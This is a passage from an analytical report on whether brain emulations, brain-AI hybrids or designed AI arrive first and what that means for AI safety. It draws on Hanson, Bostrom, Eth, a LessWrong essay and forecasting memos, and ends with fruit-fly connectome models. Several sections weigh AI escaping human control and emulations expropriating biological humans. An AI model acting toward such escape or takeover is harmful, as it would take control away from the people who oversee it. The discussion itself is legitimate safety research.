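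The dip occurs because human values emerge mostly at high similarity. If they increased in proportion to similarity, the formula would add two straight lines, and their sum would be a straight line with no dip in the middle. Bostrom thinks that capturing a person's values might require a very accurate copy, which is some reason to expect this pattern, but nobody has measured how values change with similarity.

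The height of the right-hand end is even less well supported. Changing the 2 in the formula to 0.9 preserves the dip but gives an emulation a slightly lower score than de novo AI. The J shape assumes that emulations are safest, so the graph is not a reason to believe that they are.

The left-hand end has also become harder to draw since 2017. Eth thought that specifying values such as fairness or happiness for a machine would be a Herculean task. Developers of language models largely avoid this task because the models learn a great deal about human values from text and feedback. Learning about those values doesn't ensure that a model will be guided by them. Still, the models have acquired something human without copying anyone's brain, and similarity to a brain doesn't capture that.

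### Where hybrids fall on the curve

Taken literally, the curve is unfavorable to gradual change. In the invented formula, reducing similarity from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score from 2 to 1.41. At 0.8 the score is 1.02, barely better than de novo AI. At that point the system has lost most of the benefit of human values and is still nearly as messy as a brain. Further changes take the score through its minimum before the system becomes one designed to be understandable.

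The firm's later changes to the engineer could follow this path. Once it has pruned her synapses and distilled several brain regions, the result is no longer a faithful copy of her. No one understands how it works either, because the firm trained the replacement networks to match recordings.

If the curve is roughly right, a clean second transition is worth aiming for, whether or not it would happen by default. Emulations who wanted designed AI should build it as a separate system that they could test and switch off, rather than turn themselves into it piece by piece. Eth makes a related point about neuromorphic AI, which he admits emulations could make easier to build. He hopes that smart emulations would see the danger and wait for de novo AI instead.

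An intact emulation with added tools may not be on the curve. In stage A the engineer still has her whole brain, and a de novo AI answers her questions through a screen. It would make no sense to average the two and call the pair half similar to a brain. The pair might be about as safe as she is if she checks the tool's work and makes the decisions, or as dangerous as the tool if she just approves whatever it proposes. To place them, the graph would need at least one more axis, for how much the designed part influences what the pair does.

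With the module in stage B, every emulated neuron is still there, but the synapses have adapted to signals that no human brain receives. An inspector who counted surviving neurons would put her at the safe end, but might not after comparing her decisions with those of the original.

Eth's paper discusses a hybrid that has no obvious place on his graph. An AI would connect directly to people's nervous systems and carry out their wishes, while the people more or less acted as its limbic system, the part of the brain most associated with emotion and motivation. Eth thinks emulations would suit this better than living people, because a virtual brain is easier to connect and might run fast enough to keep up with rival AI. He presents this hybrid as a possible safety measure, but it contains the same powerful designed component that makes other hybrids worrying, so its safety would depend on whether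 the human part really kept control.

### A real step with blurred edges

The engineer's story suggests an objection to this way of thinking. If there is no moment when she becomes de novo AI, perhaps the second transition is only a label for a long series of upgrades.

Intermediate cases don't make the difference between an unmodified emulation and a system designed from scratch any smaller, just as day and night differ even though no particular minute separates them. An unmodified emulation gets its values from a person and has the limits of a human brain, but neither has to be true of a designed system. A world run by one kind could therefore be very unlike a world run by the other.

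Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, explains why the intermediate cases might not last. He expects enhancements for biological people, including brain-computer interfaces, to keep them competitive with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months, because AI would improve rapidly while brains stayed much the same, "rendering human-AI cyborg basically AI systems". This could happen without anyone removing the human part. The argument applies less directly to emulations, since operators can speed them up and edit them, but if there is a limit to how much emulated brains can improve, the AI part of a hybrid should eventually surpass them too.

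Steady growth could bring about the change quite quickly. Suppose a module contributes one eighth as much as the emulated brain to their joint output, and its contribution doubles every six months while the brain's stays the same. After three years the module contributes eight times as much as the brain, and the brain's share of the output has fallen from 89% to 11% without any sudden jump. A historian could reasonably call those three years the second transition. If the module's contribution doubled every month, the same change would take six months.

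So the second transition can be real without happening on a specific date. This preserves part of the emulation-first argument, but not the premise that emulations would foresee the transition. In the example, the two contributions become equal after eighteen months, and nothing special happens that day. Output is also a poor guide to control, since a small emulated region might be able to veto every plan while a much larger one only drafts reports.

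Shulman concludes that the benefit of enhancement would have to come mainly from better early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI, because enhanced people couldn't stay competitive for long. The same probably applies to hybrids. The engineer and her employer would need to settle what the module may decide while her own brain still does most of the thinking, when neither of them has much reason to think that a transition has begun.

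## The view that emulations give way to designed software by degrees

Hanson expects one sudden transition, when emulations become cheap enough to replace human workers. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the economy that would follow. After that transition, he expects emulations to compete with designed software one task at a time and to keep a share of the work for a long while. Bostrom describes a similar competition between designed software and the parts of each emulated mind, and he fears that it could leave no conscious beings.

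### Why some old technologies last

Hanson starts from ordinary technologies. Air conditioning has displaced fans and thick walls in most buildings in rich, hot places, but builders still use wood long after steel arrived, and people with cars still walk. He thinks the outcome depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is compared with how much that advantage varies between uses.

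A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that the advantage of designed software over emulations, measured across all the mental tasks in the economy, follows a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. Emulations keep the tasks on which the advantage is negative, so their share is

Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where Φ gives the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If *m* is twice *s*, emulations keep about 2% of tasks. If the average advantage is the same but tasks vary four times as much, they keep about 31%.

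Hanson expects *s* to be large because mental tasks vary enormously, as do the people and programs that do them. Computers now have an advantage in almost every task because their hardware keeps improving while the human brain doesn't. Emulation would remove that advantage, since emulations and designed software could run on the same hardware. Hanson therefore expects emulations to regain many of the tasks that biological people had already lost to software. After that, *m* would rise only as fast as designed software improved relative to emulations.

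One very large innovation could still raise *m* by several times *s* at once. Hanson thinks people who imagine a team "inventing" AGI have this in mind, and he considers it unlikely enough that only a small minority should study it. Innovation in computer science, as in other fields, has mostly come in small pieces.

The argument's weak point is the inference that emulations and designed software compete on equal terms because they share hardware. If emulations need far more of that hardware, the extra cost raises *m* in all cases, much as the old hardware gap did.

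### Brain code and written code

Emulations would keep work only if they did some of it better than designed software. Hanson explains why they might in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, which treats the contents of a brain as a kind of code and compares them with the code people write.

The comparison uses two principles from programming. Abstraction means replacing many similar pieces of code with one general piece, so that programmers have only one piece to improve. Modularity means limiting how much the parts of a program depend on each other, so that a change in one part requires few changes elsewhere.

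Programmers tend to write code that is modular but not especially well organised. If no existing program is close enough to adapt, they write a new one. Memory is plentiful, so a sloppy but self-contained program is usually good enough. As they adapt it to new conditions, it becomes fragile and hard to change, which Hanson calls rot, and eventually someone writes a replacement from scratch.

Evolution had no equivalent of a programmer's blank file, because brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy, and evolution never separated software from hardware. A new ability therefore required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more efficient way of organising what was already there. Hanson thinks the very long search for such efficiencies made brain code better integrated and more abstract than anything people write. It also left the code so tangled that nobody can easily take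 out one part and use it alone. The evolved systems that people learn with show little sign of rot, although individuals do become less flexible with age.

If this is right, written code should take over small, self-contained tasks, and tasks whose requirements change so fast that a program would soon need rewriting anyway. It should also take over simple step-by-step calculation, for which a person uses an entire brain. Brain code should keep broad, stable tasks that depend on many other tasks. In a typical organisation, software would handle the details and emulated people would make the high-level decisions.

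The chip engineer's employer would then automate circuit layout and leave her to decide what to give up when the power budget conflicts with the customer's deadline. Leaving that decision to her may not preserve much human control if software prepares all her options, as with the memory module.

Hanson proposes testing the theory on code written by other code. If the theory is right, such code should be even more modular than human-written code, worse organised and quicker to rot. Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, fit the prediction, since programmers who change the text run the compiler again instead of editing its old output. A programmer who commented on the post said the same of code generated from database designs. But these generators are simple, and they reveal little about systems that learn.

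### What the 80% estimate covers

When *The Age of Em* came out, Hanson expected its analysis to usefully inform at least 5% of future situations, or 30% if his main assumptions held. He later raised his estimate to an 80% chance that the book will be a useful guide, and offered to bet on it at even odds.

He offered to bet that within the first *D* doublings of the economy after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when more than *X*% of world income is spent on emulated work, and that the book will be a useful guide to that period. He gave no values for *D* or *X*, though he thought the scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income.

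Hanson calls the 80% unconditional, but the bet's time period begins only once emulations are cheap, and its wording doesn't specify who wins if that never happens. The estimate seems much more informative about whether cheap emulations would find lasting work than about whether anyone will build them.

It also covers a short period. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says the era ends when the economy changes again to "something new, I know not what". In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, he put its length at a year or two and said he "can say little" about what might follow. He therefore isn't predicting that emulations will remain competitive with designed software forever.

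Hanson measures time in doublings of the economy, so a change that takes only a year or two could still count as gradual. According to a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he thinks the economy could go from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few months or faster. Ten doublings would take 150 years at today's rate but ten months at one a month. At the faster rate, a handover spread over ten doublings could feel slow to fast emulated workers and abrupt to everyone else.

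Caplan finds monthly economic doubling absurd because each doubling would have to overcome new bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, and these bottlenecks would arrive faster and faster. If he is right, biological people would have much longer to watch and respond to the handover.

### Outsourcing from inside a mind

Bostrom, who has written about this danger since 2004, returns to it in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 18*, another of the reading-group summaries, describes the argument that artificial minds may outsource more and more of their thinking and so become less distinct as individuals.

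An emulated accountant might start by paying for a specialised module to do her arithmetic, because doing it herself is slower and costs more. Later she might replace her memory for tax law the same way, and then her planning. Clients pay for finished accounts, so a competitor who does all his own thinking would charge more and lose business. Nobody here wants to abolish people, but competition gives them no reason to keep conscious experience if it isn't the most effective way to earn a wage. Bostrom warns that the result could be a highly advanced civilisation with nobody there to benefit from it. Evolution produced valuable things such as happiness under different conditions, and they may not survive selection under new ones.

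Hanson is mostly thinking of whole emulated workers losing jobs to separate programs, whereas Bostrom's accountant keeps her job but loses parts of her mind. Which of these happens depends largely on how much it costs to divide a mind into parts.

Suppose a mind has five functions. Each costs $10 an hour to run as an emulation and $6 as a module. Every link between an emulated function and a module needs a translator that costs $3.

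- **The functions form a chain, each linked only to its neighbours.** Replacing the function at one end saves $4 and requires one translator, for a gain of $1. Replacing the next one saves another $4 and requires no extra translator, because the border simply moves along. The firm has a reason to keep going until nothing emulated is left.
- **Every function is linked to every other.** Replacing one function saves $4 but requires four translators, which cost $12. Replacing two or three also loses money. The firm gains only if it replaces at least four of the five at once.

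Real brains are somewhere in between, with identifiable regions but dense connections everywhere. If they are closer to the second case, as Hanson's account suggests, parts of an emulated mind would be hard to outsource, and emulated minds would stay whole for longer. But when a firm did replace one, it would replace nearly all of it at once. The economy could then change gradually while the design used for each job changed abruptly. If brains are closer to a chain, the engineer's slow conversion is more likely.

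Hanson notes that code connects more easily to other code of the same kind. This protects brain code while most functions are still emulated. Once most have been replaced by modules, the same effect favours the modules, and the last emulated functions are the most profitable to replace. In the example chain, replacing the fifth function saves $4 plus the cost of the remaining translator.

### Why Hanson is calm and Bostrom is not

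Hanson concludes that people who worry about AI can reasonably wait for clearer signs of trouble, because designed software would improve gradually relative to the rest of the economy. *Foom Update* also gives a historical reason for waiting. How to control a thing usually depends on its details, so people have tended to work out the controls once they had examples. Nobody in the year 1000 could have usefully planned how to control cars or international courts.

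This is a good argument about dangers that show up early as small, visible failures, but outsourcing need not produce any. Every module could do what its buyer wanted, and every accountant could be better at her job afterwards. There would be no accident to learn from, and by the time the loss was obvious, the people best placed to object might have outsourced the relevant parts of their judgement.

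Hanson and Bostrom also have different outcomes in mind. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces, Hanson compares people who reject a future of emulations to parents who disown a child. He asks them to study what their descendants enjoy and take pride in first, and accepts that some may still disown them. This is a reasonable request on behalf of emulated people with unfamiliar lives, but it doesn't address Bostrom's worry about descendants who enjoy nothing.

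Gradual change is less reassuring if emulations run very fast. Caplan points out that if they live through millennia in one calendar year, even a 0.5% chance per generation that they expropriate biological humans comes to about 40% a year. Hanson replied that he had offered reasonable hope, not guarantees. Caplan's figure depends heavily on the emulations' speed. At the 2026 memo's maximum of five times human speed, a 25-year generation would take five calendar years, and the risk would be about 0.1% a year. Slow emulations would therefore give less cause for worry, but they would also be worse at competing with designed software.

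### A rival that gives up compatibility

Someone might deliberately build minds unlike human ones, though neither Hanson nor Bostrom needs to assume this. In a 2025 online discussion about aligning AI through uploading, a critic asked which of two competing companies or governments would win if one used only uploaded people and the other built custom minds. The custom minds could hold a million items in working memory, split into several selves and recombine, and handle advanced mathematics by intuition. Their builder would accept that they were no longer compatible with human minds.

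The proposal's defender gave several answers. Governments could ban reckless modification. Emulations might learn to improve themselves so well that they would give up almost nothing by staying human. Or most companies could adopt reasonable standards early and go on to control most of the world's resources.

Such a head start is temporary if staying human carries a cost. Suppose the companies that keep to the standards begin with nine times the resources of their rival, and the rival's resources grow 10% faster each year. The rival would catch up in about 23 years, or in less than two if the economy moved twelve times as fast. To stay ahead, those companies would have to stop the rival or bring the cost of compatibility close to zero.

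Hybrids make both harder. The rival can start with ordinary emulations and make one profitable change at a time, instead of building a new mind from scratch. Each change puts pressure on the more cautious firms to copy it, and each may look too small to ban. The chip firm was in this position when it added the memory module. Competition can produce hybrids just by favouring the next modification, even if it doesn't favour the best possible designed mind.

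### What AI progress has done to the argument

The main objection to Hanson is that AI has improved faster, and become more general, than he expected. When Bergal interviewed him for *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (2019), Hanson thought human-level AI was a century away, or perhaps several, and doubted that a few big improvements would account for much of the progress.

The estimate of a century or more looks badly wrong. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying in September that he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Even people who follow the field closely have struggled to keep up. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made predictions for the year in mid-January, and by early March its prediction of the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed much too conservative.

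Mathematics and programming may be special cases because their results are often easy to check. The title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* includes that qualification (SWE is software engineering). Economic advice is a better test of Hanson's claim that brains keep broad, tangled work. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026), who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of 35, says he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. This is an estimate rather than an experimental result, and many former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. If he is right, AI can already replace most of a team that ranged from recent graduates to experienced academics.

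Furman's example partly supports Hanson too. Furman separates reproducing what the council used to do from working out what it should do in future, which he considers more important. Aaronson thinks the Singularity has begun, but calls it "wildly unevenly distributed" and notes that he still unloads his own dishwasher. Hanson's model predicts such unevenness when software's advantage varies widely between tasks.

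Several economists and computer scientists also expect AI to change work more slowly than it advances in the laboratory. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article on AI and economic growth, compares the economy to a chain whose weak links are the tasks machines can't yet do. These tasks hold back output however good machines are at everything else. He expects this to slow AI's effects but not prevent them, and thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

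The record since 2019 is strong evidence against Hanson's dates but much weaker evidence against his picture of uneven displacement. People still disagree about what it implies for sudden jumps. Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson on this, was surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems needed and how quickly they improved with more computing power. Others see the same years as the steady progress Hanson predicted.

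Large language models may do the most damage to Hanson's contrast between brain code and written code. He mentions only in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets produces a few parts of artificial code. Large language models come from that kind of process, and they don't resemble the modular programs he describes. Developers train each model with a fixed number of adjustable values, and the resulting abilities are spread through the network and hard to separate. Hanson argues that brains are general because evolution had to fit many abilities into limited hardware. If that is the reason, training could produce the same strengths without copying anyone's brain, and emulations would lose their special advantage in broad, tangled work.

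Hanson has answered parts of the objection. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he argues that technologies rarely advance in one large jump, that they rarely improve abilities broadly, and that a single project can rarely keep a powerful technology secret for long. One reader replied that large jumps and broad improvements tend to go together, since an AI able to improve itself would advance quickly and be broadly useful. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson allows that a fast-growing AI economy might run on systems like today's language models. He returns to the emulation scenario in a recorded talk, *The Age of EM* (2026).

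Progress in designed AI can't directly refute the 80% estimate, because the period it covers hasn't started. But it makes a large *X* less likely. Hanson expected emulations to make a comeback, which seems plausible if designed software is still narrow when the first affordable emulation arrives. If designed software is already general and much cheaper to run, emulations may never do enough of the work for designed software to replace them gradually.

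## The view that hybrids or designed AI arrive before any faithful emulation

Hanson's economy and Bostrom's outsourcing accountant both require whole emulated workers whom firms can afford. In two other views, a world of such workers never comes about. In one, researchers will have useful brain-like components long before they can copy a person, so neuromorphic AI and hybrids come first. In the other, de novo AI reaches human level while emulation is still at least a year away, and perhaps decades.

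### Useful parts before a whole person

Bostrom gave a short version of the first position in a 2014 article for The Conversation. He wrote that early findings from a project to copy a person would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", and that its later technology would first yield "a distorted human-ish mind". Only a more advanced version could preserve someone's beliefs, desires and personality.

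The spillover is plausible because copying a person takes much more knowledge than building AI that borrows from brains. Eth points out that neuromorphic AI requires an understanding of concepts rather than the understanding of details that emulation requires. If neuroscientists can't explain how the brain performs some step, a developer of neuromorphic AI can substitute any algorithm that does the same job, but doing so in an emulation would lose part of the person. The last discovery an AI developer needs might therefore be only one of thousands needed to copy a person.

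Investors already favour the developers. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that hopes to build brain-inspired models that use far less power than language models. Dedicated funding for brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Flourish's reported round alone would be more than ten times the whole emulation field's annual budget.

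*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, adds a reason to think even a finished emulation wouldn't stay intact for long. The poster expects emulations to be extremely easy to alter. Engineers could make any neuron fire at will, or change the number of receptors on its surface to change what the emulation finds pleasant. They could also run billions of cheap experiments to learn which structures do what.

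The poster then describes a hypothetical employer, "The Boss", who wants fast, focused workers and no trouble from regulators or protesters. Altered emulations would suit him better than faithful ones, and a system that nobody regards as a person would suit him best. Uploaded people who controlled their own software would probably edit it too, since few would choose to keep a disease such as vascular dementia. The poster concludes that emulation won't be a recognisable stage of AI development for any significant time.

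This view depends largely on whether parts of an emulated brain can do useful work on their own. Stroke patients, mentioned in the thread, usually keep most of their abilities after losing a small region. That is decent evidence that a brain can run without some of its parts, but hardly evidence that those parts could work on their own. If Hanson is right that brain code is badly tangled, The Boss may be able to trim his emulated workers long before he can extract the parts he wants in working form.

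The thread calls any heavily altered emulation neuromorphic. In this report, such an emulation counts as an enhanced emulation or a hybrid, because it may still have some of the scanned person's values.

### Solving between 5% and 95% of the problem

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same spillover to argue against pursuing emulation. The essayist agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful, and probably worth its risks given the danger from AI, but objects to the work leading up to one.

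In the essay's terms, a partial brain emulation is anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful. It need not think or speak, and an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. Some aspects of the brain are much harder to measure than others because they are deeper, smaller, slower or rarer. Researchers will therefore master some years before others, and AI developers are well placed to exploit whatever becomes available. Solving the whole brain would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be "quite bad", because it would strengthen AI without producing a person who could help to control it.

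Machine learning makes the problem worse. Suppose a team can't measure how synapses change over several hours, so it trains a network to supply the missing rule. A rule that works is much easier to find than the one human brains use. The resulting system might behave like a person for thirty seconds, then gradually diverge because it learns differently from a human. The team would have built a hybrid while trying to build an emulation.

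The inequality given earlier for the emulation-first argument leaves out the chance that the project fails in this way. Let *q* be the probability that an emulation programme produces emulations first, let *R* be the total risk if it does, and let *n* be the risk if it produces neuromorphic AI instead. The programme lowers the overall risk only if

*qR* + (1 − *q*)*n* < *a*,

where *a* is again the risk of going straight to de novo AI. Suppose *a* is 20%, *R* is 14.5% and *n* is 30%, since Bostrom and Eth both consider neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind. The programme then needs about a 65% chance of reaching emulation first. These numbers are invented, but they show how a project with a good goal could be a bad bet.

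Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has argued for mapping connectomes, replied to the essay that the effect depends on which part of the brain researchers come to understand. He agrees that a project aimed at full human emulation would probably do harm. But he thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that neuroscientists have already studied in tens of thousands of papers, and that a whole-brain connectome would add little to that work. Because a connectome is a snapshot, it might in principle show what an animal knows, but not how it learns.

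Byrnes expects a connectome to be more useful for understanding innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion. He says these drives depend on a few thousand small and very different groups of neurons, and that laboratories characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries.

If he is right about the anatomy, the cortex's learning algorithm may be one of the first parts of the brain that engineers can reuse, because it is repeated many times and well studied. The drives would come much later. Early brain-like AI could then learn as people do while lacking compassion, the combination Bostrom feared. Mapping the drives first would be a sensible response.

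Another commenter suggested emulating flies first, then mice, then small primates. An emulated mouse wouldn't turn into a superintelligence, and people could check whether it behaved like a real mouse. The essayist answered that someone else could multiply the mouse's cortex many times over and train the result. But nobody has shown that an enlarged mouse cortex would outperform existing AI, and the commenter thought that AI companies were advancing well without one.

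The essayist answers with a dilemma. If a human emulation could do something decisive that AI can't, the project must put that ability into a computer before it finishes, and others could take it. If the emulation couldn't, there would be little reason to build it. This argument works against people who want emulations because emulations could improve themselves. It is weaker against people who want them because they trust a particular person's judgement, since AI developers would gain much less by copying that.

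The range of 5% to 95% also makes usefulness sound more all-or-nothing than the essayist thinks it is. In the comments, the essayist guesses that a copy accurate for about thirty seconds would be no better than a modern language model. Large teams of copies that each stayed accurate for five or ten hours might begin to help with a problem as hard as AI safety, and a month of accuracy would probably be enough. The dangerous range could therefore end well before anyone has a copy that stays accurate for life, though probably not before someone works out how memories form.

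### Designed AI first

The second position rests on estimates of when each technology will arrive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives the late 2040s as an optimistic estimate for the first human brain emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Saad (2025) thinks detailed emulations of the human brain may not be feasible for decades, if ever. The memo forecasts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten.

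Even the late 2040s may be too early for the kind of emulation the safety argument depends on. Schons expects the first models to combine data from many individuals, because nobody can record enough from one. The result would be a generic human brain with no particular person's memories or character. Eth places a model like that somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. Nobody could choose a trustworthy person as the source for such a model.

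AGI could itself speed up neuroscience, so emulation might follow it closely. The memo argues that the gap would still be about a year or more. Very capable AI could trace neurons in images almost for free and design better experiments, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. Three steps have to happen largely in sequence:

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
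|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on at least one mouse | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks to months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation takes weeks, and imaging depends on the number of microscopes |

These steps take 7 to 20 months if done one after another. The memo's own estimate is about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and quite possibly more than twelve. Skipping the mouse would be reckless, because a team couldn't scan the same person again if it later discovered that it should have recorded another kind of molecule.

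More funding can speed up only part of this process. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 specialised microscopes, and scanning it in three months would take about 64,000. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The memo assumes that factories could build the remaining microscopes while the neurons were growing.

The order of events looks more certain than the length of the gap between them. The memo's author doubts that a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, because any method has to extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, but admits not having looked very hard for one. Simulated molecules might replace some of the laboratory-grown neurons. The length of the gap also depends on when one starts counting. AI that falls short of AGI can already help with neuroscience,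 so some of the work may be done by the time people agree that AGI has arrived. Schons doubts that this help would add up to much, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps that require hands-on skill.

If this position is right, the order of events in the chip engineer's story is reversed. By the time brain scanning became possible, her firm would already have an AI that designed chips at a tiny fraction of the cost of running an emulation. The firm would then have to decide whether any part of her was worth adding. It wouldn't need her skill at circuit layout. According to the memo, the case for using an emulation would have to rest on something that requires a human, such as a specific person's values or way of reflecting. The firm might therefore start at stage E, with one emulated region giving opinions to a designed system, and never use an emulation of her whole brain.

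### What happens to the four premises

If neuromorphic AI and hybrids come first, the third premise of the emulation-first argument does not apply, because there would be no emulated researchers to build AI more carefully. The fourth premise also fails, because capable AI would grow out of brain research piece by piece. A faithful copy of a person, if anyone made one, would still keep that person's values. People could test and copy the components, but they could not predict much about a whole person's behavior from that of a patch of cortex.

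If de novo AI comes first, the event that emulations were supposed to prepare for will have begun before they arrive. The first two premises would still apply to emulations that arrived later, but the third would only describe what emulations would have done if they had come first.

Emulations could still help if they arrived after AGI but before AI that escapes human control. That would require the step from AGI to uncontrollable superintelligence to take longer than the year or more needed to produce an emulation. It would also require emulations to contribute something that cheaper AI and biological people couldn't. The memo expresses doubt about both conditions.

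### Whether better probes would change the order

Eth accepts that emulation research could produce neuromorphic AI first, and would support speeding up the research only if doing so didn't make that outcome more likely. He thinks one technology, nanoscale neural probes, could meet this condition. These probes, which don't exist yet, would be small enough to record what happens inside individual synapses of a living brain.

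He argues that much of the brain's computation happens inside cells. Microscope images of dead tissue show structure but no activity, while neurons in a dish may behave differently from neurons in a brain. Someone copying a person would therefore probably need the probes. A developer of neuromorphic AI could often manage without them, so the probes would mostly remove an obstacle to emulation.

Eth acknowledges that they would also help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI. He expects this to matter less, because emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together, so a small push is more likely to change which of those two comes first.

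Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2050 and emulation in 2052, while de novo AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2070. Neuromorphic AI would then have a 50% chance of arriving first.

- If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation has a 60% chance of coming first and neuromorphic AI has none.
- If they bring emulation forward by only four years, neuromorphic AI still beats it, and the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first rises to 57.5%.

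Whether the probes help or do harm depends on a difference of two years in their effect on emulation. If de novo AI arrives before the mid-2040s, they change nothing either way.

Eth's premise about the probes is also disputed. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap proposed combining scans of dead tissue with experiments on neurons in dishes, and the memo's timetable relies on a similar plan. Newer methods that swell the tissue also let researchers stain particular receptors, so a scan can now capture some chemistry as well as shape. If that is enough for emulation, it doesn't need the probes, which might then be more useful to people looking for the brain's general principles.

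### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

A calculation in the memo seems to contradict the case against emulation research. The memo estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of current AI progress, since most major advances of recent decades, including transformers, drew little or nothing from it. A $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.2% of a year, so the investment would bring powerful AI forward by about a day.

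An average speedup of a day can come with a small chance of a much larger one. The memo also includes a scenario with a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience reveals something fundamental and moves AI forward by five years. The investment is about 0.7% of a decade's spending, so it has roughly a 0.14% chance of causing that discovery. The average speedup is still under three days, but nearly all of it comes from a rare and serious outcome.

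The essayist can accept these figures, because most past emulation research didn't get very far, and the argument against emulation concerns a project that comes close to succeeding. Such a project would also be much bigger. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $30 billion programme would bring AI forward by seven or eight months instead of a day. This extrapolation is crude, since much of the money would go on microscopes, but it suggests that the memo's reassurance applies more to modest grants than to an attempt to complete an emulation.

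### A moratorium on AI

The memo concedes that emulations could matter if governments recognised the danger of further AI development and agreed to stop it. Emulation researchers would then have time to catch up, and emulations could exist before uncontrollable AI. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that the world could sustain a moratorium, or about 1% for both.

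Extra funding now would do little even in that case. The memo's estimate is that $100 million would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, because advanced AI would redo most of the earlier work. Those days matter only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed during them. Suppose emulation takes *T* months, the moratorium has the same probability *h* of collapsing each month, and the investment saves Δ months. The chance that it makes the difference is about

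*h*Δ exp(−*hT*),

which is largest when *h* = 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months, that maximum is 0.9%. The memo's author uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure and generously assumes that success would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplied by the 1% chance of being in such a world, the benefit is about three in a million.

The prospects for emulation depend heavily on when the moratorium begins. The one-year timetable assumes help from extremely capable AI. If governments stopped AI development before such systems existed, emulation might take the decades that Schons expects. A moratorium with a constant risk of collapse and an average life of ten years has a 90% chance of lasting one year but only a 14% chance of lasting twenty. Emulation therefore has the best chance if the moratorium starts late enough for AI to speed up the neuroscience but early enough for people to still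 control the AI.

Governments would also have to exempt emulation research from the ban. One commenter on the essay thinks that funding it would be the safest option once AI research had stopped. The essayist replies that emulation research "is AGI research", and that its discoveries would make the ban harder to maintain. The essayist allows that rushing to finish an emulation could make sense in one situation, where another group has already worked out the brain's main algorithms but hasn't yet turned them into dangerous AI. The emulation project would then reveal little new, but the ban would have to restrain people who already knew how to build the prohibited AI.

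## What drives the behaviour of a coupled system: evidence from fruit fly brain models

If engineers can emulate useful parts of a brain before they can emulate a whole person, they will connect those parts to trained software, and it will matter whether the brain parts or the software determine what the combined system does. The chip firm faces the same question about its engineer and her memory module. Nobody can study this in a human emulation yet, but researchers can study it in models of fruit flies. They have mapped the fly's whole nervous system, simulated it, and connected the simulation to trained controllers and virtual bodies. Some of these models are hybrids on the scale of a whole brain.

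### From a wiring map to a running model

A modeller starts by turning the connectome into a large table of numbers, the signed connection matrix. Each entry gives the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*:

*W*ᵢⱼ = *s*ⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ *w*

The number of synapses, *n*ᵢⱼ, comes from microscope images. The sign *s*ⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Software predicts this sign from the appearance of the neuron's synapses. The last factor, *w*, is the effect of a single synapse. Nobody has measured it for every connection, so modellers usually choose one value for the whole brain.

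The matrix doesn't determine when a neuron fires. For that, most fly models use a simple rule called leaky integrate-and-fire. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, write it as two equations:

τₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

τₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

- *v* is the neuron's voltage and *v*₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts.
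- *g* is the input the neuron is currently receiving from others, also in millivolts.
- *t* is time.
- τₘ, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest.
- τₛ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades.

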